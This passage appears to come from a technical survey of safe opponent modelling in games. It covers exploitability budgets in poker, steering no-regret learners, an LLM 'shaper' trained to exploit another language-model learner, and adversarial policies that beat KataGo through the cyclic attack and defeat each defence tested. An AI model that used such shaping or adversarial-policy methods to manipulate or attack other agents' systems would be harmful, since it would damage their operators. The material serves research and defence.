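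The budget holds even if the counterpart knows the agent's current strategy. The counterpart can do no better than play a best reply, and the agent has already calculated how much that would win. This calculation doesn't use the model, so a bad model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot push the expected loss above the budget. However, the counterpart must not be able to foresee the agent's random choices, because exploitability is an average over them.

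The main test used 24 scripted counterparts and matches of 800 hands. Some made one or two glaring mistakes, while others strayed slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The gains below are averages over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain, chips a hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the counterpart's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best reply to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
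| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.15 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | No limit |

The binary gate plays the equilibrium strategy, uses a tenth of hands to test a suspected weakness, and switches to a full best reply once its winnings confirm the weakness. CS-RNR earned 6.2 times as much as the binary gate. The simple mixture earned slightly more than CS-RNR but was almost 14 times as exploitable. A best reply is extreme even when the model of the counterpart is close to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper is the best reply to a counterpart that plays rock 34% of the time and splits the rest equally.

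Most of the improvement over the mixture comes from the restricted response itself, since fixing *p* at 0.5 did almost as well as CS-RNR. The final check matters because nobody knows beforehand which *p* will be safe. On a smaller group of counterparts, fixing *p* at 0.7 went 65% over the budget. The best *p* also varies between counterparts. With an exact model of a counterpart that called too often, an agent using *p* = 0.5 got 46% of the possible gain and was 6% as exploitable as the best reply, but against a counterpart with a milder deviation, the agent could gain almost nothing within the budget.

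CS-RNR earned only about 18% of what a best reply to the true strategy would have, largely because deviations take so long to confirm. Confirming a rise in one frequency from 10% to 28% takes around a thousand observations, but an 800-hand match supplies only 40 to 155 for each type of situation. With a detector suited to longer matches, the agent acted against only 1 of the 12 slightly deviating counterparts in 800 hands, 5 in 2,400 and 7 in 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it won nothing from three counterparts whose mistakes were worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, because the mistakes came up too rarely.

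The agent also played 36,000 hands against adaptive counterparts across Leduc, the larger Leduc and Liar's Dice. Its expected loss never exceeded the calculated exploitability by more than 0.005 chips, the test's tolerance. The limit is mathematically proven, so the test mainly shows that the program implements it correctly. One counterpart played an exact best reply every time the agent changed strategy. The agent's worst expected loss was 0.063 a hand, while a version without a budget lost 1.79 on average.

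However, the budget applies to each hand separately, so the guarantee alone would allow an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands and 1,500 over 10,000. A designer could reduce the budget over time, as McCracken and Bowling do, or tie it to gifts.

The method also requires a game small enough to calculate the best reply exactly. Leduc has 288 distinct decision points, while limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ game states. The two players must have opposed interests, because otherwise the counterpart's best reply may not be the agent's worst case. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a method for other two-player games, in which the agent sets its confidence in the prediction and a safety margin for the loss it will risk. In the stag hunt, a margin of 0.3 below the guaranteed payoff of 3 would let an agent hunt stag at most 10% of the time,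 and it would have to risk all 3 to hunt stag every time.

### A counterpart that plays badly on purpose

Ganzfried and Sun describe a counterpart that plays very conservatively until the agent starts to take advantage, then turns aggressive. A player may do this without planning it from the start, if weak cards happen to make them look conservative and they notice and exploit that impression.

A counterpart can sometimes build a false record without losing anything. In rock-paper-scissors, it can play rock a hundred times against the agent's equilibrium strategy and break even on average. If the agent then switches to always playing paper, the counterpart can play scissors and win 1 a round until the agent notices. It could win only a third as much per round if the agent switched to the mixture of rock and paper in the earlier table.

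Statistical confidence in the model does not protect an agent against a deceiver. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, by Wang, Boularias and colleagues, represents the counterpart by a set of strategies that very probably contains the real one, and the agent very probably earns at least the value of the game. But a deceiver can make its record point to a strategy that it is about to abandon.

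CS-RNR was tested against a version of this attack in Leduc poker. The counterpart deviated strongly from equilibrium until the agent began to exploit it, then played a best reply. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand over the match. Without a budget, it lost 1.25 on average and more than 3 on some hands. The agent's slowness to confirm a deviation also helped, since a deceiver has to play conspicuously badly before the agent starts exploiting it. But CS-RNR pools all the hands it has seen, so a long deception would keep distorting its model after the counterpart had changed, and the agent could keep losing up to its budget on every hand.

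Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, the agent risks nothing until its counterpart has made real mistakes, and the counterpart can win back no more than it lost through them. Deception therefore cannot bring the agent's total expected payoff below the value of the game, though the agent may end up with no profit from the counterpart's apparent weakness.

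## Counterparts that learn, and counterparts that steer learners

A counterpart's strategy depends on what the agent does if the counterpart learns, or if it plays badly until the agent takes advantage and then switches. Each of the agent's actions then earns a payoff now and also affects how the counterpart will play later.

Suppose two players repeat the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). The agent doesn't know how often its counterpart will cooperate, so its set of beliefs includes every fixed probability from 0 to 1. Defecting is the best reply to each of them, so an agent using unanimity, maxmin or minimax regret will defect. But the counterpart may be playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects gets 3 in the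 first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 102, while an agent that always cooperates gets 200.

This set of beliefs already includes every fixed probability, so widening it can't solve the problem. The set has to contain ways of responding instead, each of which specifies the counterpart's move after every sequence of moves the agent might have made. In a ten-round game there are 1,023 such sequences, so there are 2¹⁰²³ ways of responding even for a counterpart that never randomises. If the agent applies maxmin to all of them, it defects again, because one of them is to defect whatever the agent does. To benefit from the larger set, the agent has to narrow it, usually by assuming that the counterpart's memory is limited.

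### External, swap and policy regret

Regret has the same weakness. Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its total regret over all rounds, and the result depends on what they compare it with. Let *aₜ* and *bₜ* be the moves of the agent and the counterpart in round *t*. External regret compares the agent's total payoff with that of the best single action:

external regret = max over *a* of Σ u(*a*, *bₜ*) − Σ u(*aₜ*, *bₜ*)

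Swap regret compares it with what the agent would have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with another. Here *f* is any rule for making the replacements, such as "play paper wherever I played rock":

swap regret = max over *f* of Σ u(*f*(*aₜ*), *bₜ*) − Σ u(*aₜ*, *bₜ*)

Both measures keep the counterpart's moves as they were. Policy regret lets them change. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined it using *bₜ*(*a*), the move the counterpart would have made in round *t* if the agent had played *a* from the start:

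policy regret = max over *a* of Σ u(*a*, *bₜ*(*a*)) − Σ u(*aₜ*, *bₜ*)

These are the results of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat:

| Agent's play | Total payoff | External regret | Swap regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 102 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Always cooperate | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Against any given move, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so the agent's external regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. To keep that number low, it must almost never cooperate, and then it earns about 1 a round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that against some counterparts, no way of playing keeps both external regret and policy regret low. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, give a similar example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with smaller payoffs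 in which two players who minimise external regret end up with 0.2 a round each, while two who play tit-for-tat get 0.6.

Against a fixed counterpart, external and policy regret are the same. Against an adaptive one, external regret measures how much better the agent would have done with other moves if the counterpart had still reacted to its actual ones, which is impossible. The 2012 paper points out that an algorithm can even lower its external regret without playing well. If some action always makes the counterpart reply in a way that leaves every option equally bad, the algorithm can repeat that action and have almost no external regret.

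### Learning how a counterpart responds

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every counterpart. Arora and colleagues prove this with a counterpart that looks only at the agent's first move and punishes one particular opening forever. An agent that opens with that move can't undo the mistake, and it can't find out beforehand which opening is safe.

If the counterpart responds only to the agent's last *m* moves, a simple remedy is for the agent to hold each action for a block of more than *m* rounds and learn from the block's average payoff. Tit-for-tat responds only to the last move, so blocks of ten rounds are long enough. A block of cooperation after a block of defection earns 0 once and then 2 nine times, an average of 1.8. A block of defection after a block of cooperation earns 3 once and then 1 nine times, an average of 1.2. An agent that compares blocks can therefore learn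 that cooperating earns more. However, using blocks slows learning. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds rises from about 1,000 for a standard algorithm to about 10,000 for the same algorithm with blocks.

Policy regret still compares the agent only with a single action repeated throughout. Liu and colleagues also compare it with strategies that respond to the history of play and change over time. They prove that the agent can keep this broader regret low only if the comparison strategy changes slowly and neither that strategy nor the counterpart has perfect recall. Limiting memory to a fixed number of rounds isn't enough, because a player that remembers only the last round can still carry older information forward by encoding it in its moves. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of past moves fades exponentially. Under this and some other assumptions, they give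 algorithms that reached more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt.

Arora and colleagues proved in 2018 that if two players both use stable no-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if the other player's last few moves barely change what it does, and most standard algorithms qualify. The result offers limited reassurance, because the theorem's version of policy regret measures only what the agent could have gained by changing its last few moves, and a stable counterpart hardly reacts to those. Two such learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma will settle on mutual defection and still have low policy regret by this measure.

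### Steering a no-regret learner

A no-regret learner, whose average external regret shrinks to zero, is cautious by design. It needs no model of the counterpart, and its long-run average payoff is at least what its security strategy guarantees. A counterpart that knows the agent is a no-regret learner can still take advantage of it.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, measure the advantage against the game's Stackelberg value, which is the highest expected payoff a player can get by openly committing to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, when the other player makes a best reply and breaks ties in the first player's favour. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver who commits to going straight gets 1, because the other driver's best reply is to swerve and get −1. Against a no-regret learner, the driver can simply go straight every round without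 announcing it, and the learner finds that it gets −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing. The learner ends up swerving for −1 a round with no regret, whereas each driver would get −0.1 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

Deng and colleagues prove that a player who knows the game can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, provided that the learner has no weakly dominated actions. In the long run it can't get more than this value if any of the following is true:

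- the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total;
- the learner has only two actions;
- the learner's average swap regret also shrinks to zero.

In other games, the steering player can sometimes get more. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always play an action that would have earned the highest total payoff so far, or close to it. Deng and colleagues show how to exploit them in a game like this one, where the steering player's payoff is listed first.

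| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steering player gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But Right is a best reply only if the steering player plays Top at least half the time, in which case the steering player averages 0 or less. It always gets 0 when the learner plays Left and −2 when the learner plays Middle, so the steering player's Stackelberg value is 0.

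Now suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that plays whichever action has the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Steering player's move | Learner's action | Steering player's total for these rounds | Learner's total for these rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

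During the first half, Left's total rises to 50 and Middle's falls to −500. After the switch to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Middle is now the best action by far, but it needs all 500 rounds to make up for its earlier losses. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the steering player averages 0.9 a round. Always playing the current leader isn't a no-regret algorithm, but some randomised versions, such as multiplicative weights, are, and they behave nearly the same way here if the game is long enough.

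The learner finishes with a total of 0, so it has missed a gain rather than suffered a net loss. It would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right, and this is its swap regret. Its external regret doesn't capture the missed gain, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows how to calculate the most a player can extract from a no-regret learner in a given game. In this example, the maximum is about 1.05 a round. Some no-regret algorithm lets a steering player reach the maximum in every game, but in some games a mean-based algorithm does not.

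### Why low swap regret limits the steering player

Suppose we group the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner's swap regret is low, each action is close to a best reply to the steering player's mix of moves in that group. So within each group, the steering player does about as well as if it had committed to that mix and received a best reply, which can't earn it more than its Stackelberg value. Its average over all the groups can't exceed that value either.

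In the example, the learner faces only Bottom in the rounds where it plays Right. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a no-swap-regret learner in effect starts a new record when it changes action. In the first few rounds of that record, Middle would have earned 1 more each time, so the learner switches to Middle, and the steering player starts losing 2 a round.

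A designer can build such a learner by running one ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. Each algorithm recommends what to play in the rounds when the learner would otherwise choose that action. The learner mixes these recommendations so that it consults each algorithm with the same probability that it plays that algorithm's action. With *k* actions, this method needs about *k* times as many rounds as ordinary learning to guarantee the same average regret.

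The limit can also take many rounds to apply. In one of Hartline's examples, the steering player gets 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets a small amount ε if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because Right is the learner's only best reply whenever there is any chance of Up. But if the learner's average regret is *r*, the steering player can get as much as *r*/ε a round, up to 1. If ε is 0.01 and the learner expects payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's general bound guarantees average regret of at most 0.01 only after about 55,000 rounds. Until then, the guarantee doesn't rule out the steering player getting 1 every round.

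Hartline also notes that learners need stronger conditions than low swap regret in games where players have private information or make several moves in sequence. This matters for AI agents because most negotiations have both features.

Limiting what the steering player can gain doesn't guarantee the learner a good result. In Chicken, a no-swap-regret learner still swerves every time. Brown and colleagues also study games where every Nash equilibrium requires someone to randomise. They find that in almost all of these games, if both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, at least one could do significantly better by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead.

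### Steering without knowing the game

All of this assumes that the steering player knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that without this knowledge, no method of steering works against every no-regret learner. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the steering player does, some no-regret algorithm prevents that player from working out which game it is in, and in one of the games the player falls short of its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. The learner can do this and still meet the no-regret guarantee because the guarantee allows some bad moves, as long as they become rare.

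The protection weakens if the steering player knows how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which the steering player can infer the learner's payoffs from its moves. In one, the learner has two actions and always adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its payoff. In the other, it uses stochastic mirror ascent, a standard algorithm, with known settings. The steering player explores for a small share of the rounds, then commits to a strategy with a safety margin, so that the reply it wants is still the learner's best one even if its estimates are slightly wrong. An agent that runs a published algorithm with default settings may therefore be easier to steer than one whose method is secret.

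Brown and colleagues had earlier found that how hard a learner is to steer depends heavily on its type. In one family of games, a steering player can find its Stackelberg strategy fairly quickly against any no-swap-regret learner, but against a mean-based learner the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions. So low swap regret limits what the steering player can win but may help it reach that limit sooner.

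Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, look at the problem from the learner's side. The learner commits to an algorithm, which the opponent knows and plans the whole game around. The learner knows its own payoffs but has only a list of possible payoffs for the opponent, with a probability for each. The list narrows the enormous set of possible responses to those that would serve an opponent with payoffs on the list.

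Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can efficiently find the best algorithm that is also no-regret. It offers each type of opponent a pattern of joint play and switches to no-swap-regret learning if the opponent departs from it. Without the no-regret requirement, their method for maximising expected payoff is efficient only for small games or short lists of types. They also give an efficient algorithm for a maxmin learner, which ignores the probabilities and maximises its guaranteed payoff against the worst type on its list. This algorithm starts with an optimistic estimate of what it can achieve and becomes more cautious whenever the opponent's play contradicts that estimate.

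These methods can beat standard algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe their earlier result that in some games multiplicative weights is not Pareto-optimal, meaning that another algorithm does at least as well against every payoff the opponent might have and better against some.

### Agents trained to shape others

The steering players described so far follow strategies that theorists worked out by hand. In machine learning, opponent shaping trains an agent to influence how others learn. One of the first methods, in 2018, was Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A LOLA agent takes account of how its behaviour will change its counterpart's next update. Two LOLA agents trained together learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas ordinary learners settle on mutual defection. But LOLA requires knowledge of the counterpart's learning rule, accounts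 for only one update ahead and relies on noisy calculations.

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) avoided these problems in 2022 by treating the whole learning process as a longer game. An inner agent plays each episode, the counterpart updates between episodes, and an outer agent adjusts the inner agent to maximize its total reward over many episodes. The outer agent doesn't need to know how the counterpart learns, because it observes the effects of that learning.

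*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts this approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players start from gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each reads a description of the game and the last round's moves, then answers with a single token, such as "C" or "D". An episode lasts 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updates its weights after every episode and treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. The shaper updates only after five episodes, to increase its total payoff over all five, so it can learn to accept a loss in one episode if the learner's resulting update raises the shaper's payoff in the next. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of past outcomes, but it never sees the learner's weights.

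After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round over five training runs with different random seeds, or ten for the baselines in the last three games. The final column gives the shaper's Stackelberg value in a single round, calculated from the payoffs.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper | Shaper's Stackelberg value |
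|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Two ordinary learners always ended up defecting. The shaper got nearly the maximum of 4 by defecting while the learner continued to cooperate, which left the learner with a tenth of what it would have got from mutual defection. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

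In Chicken, the shaper soon stopped swerving, which left the learner to swerve. In matching pennies, both players showed heads about half the time, yet the shaper won more than 99% of the rounds. The learner's moves must therefore have followed a pattern the shaper could predict, even though their overall frequencies looked like equilibrium play.

Giving an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes within the episode didn't make it a shaper. Two learners still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and broke even in matching pennies. In Chicken, the better-informed learner did well with one set of action labels and badly with another, which suggests the starting policies determined the result.

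Garcia Segura and colleagues also used different labels to set the learner's initial probability of cooperating, or of swerving in Chicken, at about 75%, 50% or 25%. Learners that started out more cooperative did worse, with final payoffs of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 respectively in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1.00, 1.01 and 1.05 in Chicken. The differences are tiny, and the margins of error in the Prisoner's Dilemma overlap. Starting out less cooperative seems to make the shaper offer cooperation for longer, but it doesn't protect the learner.

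These results come from one small model choosing between two tokens, and the experimenters adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game. They also tested each shaper only with the learner it had trained alongside, so it is unclear how well it would do against a different learner. Shaping of this kind requires the learner to keep training on the interaction. A deployed model with fixed weights isn't vulnerable to it, but a model whose developer retrains it on records of its interactions might be.

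### Shaping that helps both sides

In the last two games in the table, both players did better when one was a shaper. In the stag hunt, two ordinary learners ended up hunting hare in 90% of runs, but a learner and a shaper always hunted stag. In the cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The learner then got 2.86 a round instead of 1, whereas the same learning process had lowered its payoff by 0.9 a round against a selfish shaper.

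Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, found joint gains in a larger setting, a simulation of five companies and three investors facing climate risk over 100 years. They trained agents with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, in which an agent that has recently done better than expected gives more weight to actions that benefit the others, and one that has done worse favours actions that harm them. These agents produced more total wealth than agents trained with standard methods. But individual and collective interests clearly conflicted only after the researchers made spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation.

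### Defences

Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test defences, but the payoffs in their games show how much some could help. Since each player has only two actions, any no-regret learner would eventually hold the shaper to its Stackelberg value. That would cut the shaper's payoff from 3.96 to 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 0.99 to 0 in matching pennies. The trained learners had no such guarantee, since always defecting would have earned them at least 1 a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A policy that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, which may be why further training didn't correct the mistake.

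In Chicken, the shaper got almost exactly its Stackelberg value, so low regret would not have helped the learner. In the cooperative Prisoner's Dilemma, low regret would have hurt the learner, because a no-regret learner ends up defecting whatever the shaper offers and so would have received about 1 per round instead of 2.86.

Updating more slowly can help or hurt. Holding each action for a block of rounds lets an agent see how its counterpart responds, and a slower learner gives a shaper fewer updates to influence. The learner in Deng and colleagues' example, however, lost out because it was slow to discount old results. If it had counted only the last 20 rounds, it would have moved to Middle after 11 rounds of Bottom. But with a short memory, a brief run of misleading moves is enough to change what the learner does.

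A security floor is simpler. The agent tracks how far its total payoff has fallen below what its security strategy would have guaranteed, and switches to that strategy permanently once the shortfall reaches a limit. This limits the total loss, unlike the budget for each hand in the poker example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the security strategy is to defect, which guarantees a payoff of 1 a round. With a limit of 10, the learner facing the shaper would have started defecting within about a dozen rounds. Over the 2,000 rounds of the final test, it would have earned at least 1,990, compared with about 200 without the floor. In the cooperative version, the floor would not have reduced its payoff, since 2.86 a round is well above 1.

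The floor doesn't help an agent that is already getting its security payoff. Deng and colleagues' learner could guarantee itself only 0, which is what it got, and the learner in Chicken could guarantee itself only 1. To get more, the learner in Chicken would have to commit to going straight before its counterpart does, or go straight often enough to teach the counterpart to swerve, losing 5 in each crash.

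## Counterparts trained to defeat a fixed policy

Freezing a policy before deployment protects it from shaping but gives attackers a fixed target. An attacker can train another policy, called an adversarial policy, purely to beat a copy of the frozen one.

An adversarial policy has already made its mistakes in training, out of the agent's sight, so the agent gets none of the warning it would get from a counterpart that learns during play. The adversary also changes which situations the agent meets. Ordinary training improves a policy most in the situations that come up most often. A weakness that loses the policy one training game in a million barely affects its average result, but an adversary that can create that situation will do so in every game.

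### The attack on KataGo

The main example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and compete for territory. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program can also search ahead before moving. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines for each move.

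In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. The adversaries learned only from their own moves, and when they searched ahead they used KataGo's network to predict its replies. They began as random networks that almost always lost, so the researchers first trained them against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved them on to stronger ones as they improved.

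The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained a second one against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It beat the original KataGo too:

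| KataGo's search per move | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary, which plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting KataGo.

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best reply to KataGo the way they can for a strategy in Leduc poker. An adversarial policy instead gives a lower bound on exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players draw colours at random, the value of the game is 0. An adversary that wins 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits earns 0.946 on average, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1.

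### The cyclic attack and why self-play missed it

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's own stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

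People can learn this cyclic attack. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, beat KataGo in July 2026 by playing well, but with a two-stone head start.

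In theory, idealised self-play leads to an equilibrium strategy, but actual self-play covers only the games a program happens to play against its own copies. If neither copy can attack a ring of stones effectively, misjudging one rarely loses a game, so training does little to correct the error. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that playing only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

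KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled that people had first noticed the weakness earlier, in about 2020 or 2021, and that the other Go programs he tested shared it. It became serious only when an opponent set out to create positions that exposed it.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-made positions based on the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others, and trained a new adversary against each defended program.

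Their own version of adversarial training ran for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The adversary then trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries but not the last one, which had trained against it.

The third defence used a different type of network from KataGo's. The Go programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which then fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

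| Defence | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed positions | 0% | 92%; in a test at 65,536 visits, 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Low single digits | 90%; at 65,536 visits, 42% |
| Transformer | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

None of the defences withstood a newly trained adversary. The adversaries in the table all used variants of the cyclic attack, with rings of different sizes or different stones inside them. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but what the networks learned about one did not reliably carry over to others. The transformer failed too, which makes self-play a more likely cause of the weakness than the type of network.

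Attackers needed much less computing power than the defenders had used. The adversary that won 92% of games used 8% as much as the defence, and the last adversary in the nine-round experiment used 26% of the defender's total. Tseng and colleagues also found another attack, on the KataGo network of December 2023. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing immediately. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

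### Later work on Go

Combining convolutional and transformer layers looks more promising. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates the two, trained on a million games between strong human players. The cyclic adversary succeeded against it 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same games. But this was the existing adversary, trained against KataGo, and nearly every defence does well against an adversary trained against a different system.

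KataGo adopted a transformer design in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed. That is evidence of better ordinary play, but KataGo was already very strong in ordinary play when the attack first beat it.

The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can still beat the best Go programs by playing messy, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His livestream remark is weak evidence about any particular version, but it fits the earlier results. The 2024 finding therefore still holds: stronger programs and better defences have made known attacks less effective, but no result here shows a superhuman Go program withstanding a serious attempt to train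 a new attack.

### Adapting to one exploiter and meeting another

KataGo's defenders could train for months between attacks. An agent that adapts during deployment has much less data, and each adjustment to one counterpart may help another. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, tested this by training two exploiters.

Their games used simulated robots, one shaped like a swimmer and one like an ant. The agent controlled some of the joints and gained reward when the robot moved forward, while its counterpart controlled the others and gained when it moved backward. The experiment had three steps:

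1. Shen and How trained an ensemble of five policies for each side, then trained a first exploiter against the agent's ensemble.
2. They froze this exploiter and let the agent adapt to it, using a record of ten episodes.
3. While the agent adapted, a second exploiter, which started as a copy of the first, kept training against it.

The agent's results against the first exploiter measure how well it adapted, and those against the second measure how safe the adaptation was. Shen and How's method trains the agent against a model of its counterpart. The model imitates the recorded moves, stays close to the counterpart's ensemble, and keeps learning to beat the agent. The scores below are scaled so that training directly against the first exploiter scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, while training only against the ensemble scores 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

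| Training method | Swimmer: adaptation | Swimmer: robustness | Ant: adaptation | Ant: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first exploiter itself | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Against the ensemble only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Full method | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without staying close to the ensemble | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without imitating the record | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
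| Without learning to beat the agent | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The full method achieved at least half of the available adaptation and kept most or all of the robustness. Like a restricted Nash response in poker, it gives up part of the gain against the expected counterpart to limit its losses against others. Without the ensemble, the agent adapted slightly better but became far easier to exploit, even compared with an agent trained on the first exploiter.

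These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because Shen and How chose its settings by looking at results against both exploiters. The second exploiter also gives only a lower bound on exploitability, as in Go, because a third, trained for longer or from a different starting point, might have found a worse weakness.

### Attacks through a neutral party

An agent that has prepared for its rival can still lose to one it regards as a bystander. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that took no direct part in the victims' task and influenced the victims only through the shared environment. In a driving simulation, for example, such an agent could be another car on the road. The victims and all the other agents kept fixed policies.

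The attacker usually can't see the victims' rewards in such settings. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded the neutral agents for damage to the victims and delays to their task, both of which the attacker can estimate from what its agents observe. They report that the victims' win rates fell by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. Existing defences did not stop the attacks in a few experiments.

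To anticipate this attack, an agent needs beliefs about everyone who can affect the outcome, including parties whose payoffs seem unrelated to its own. Beliefs about the rival alone are not enough, however wide a range of strategies they include. The neutral agents in these experiments had no ordinary task, so an agent that expected them to pursue one would have predicted them wrongly.

### A sample of strategies is not a guarantee

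Adversarial training amounts to applying maxmin to a short list of strategies. If the agent has trained against *c*₁ to *cₖ*, its worst result so far is

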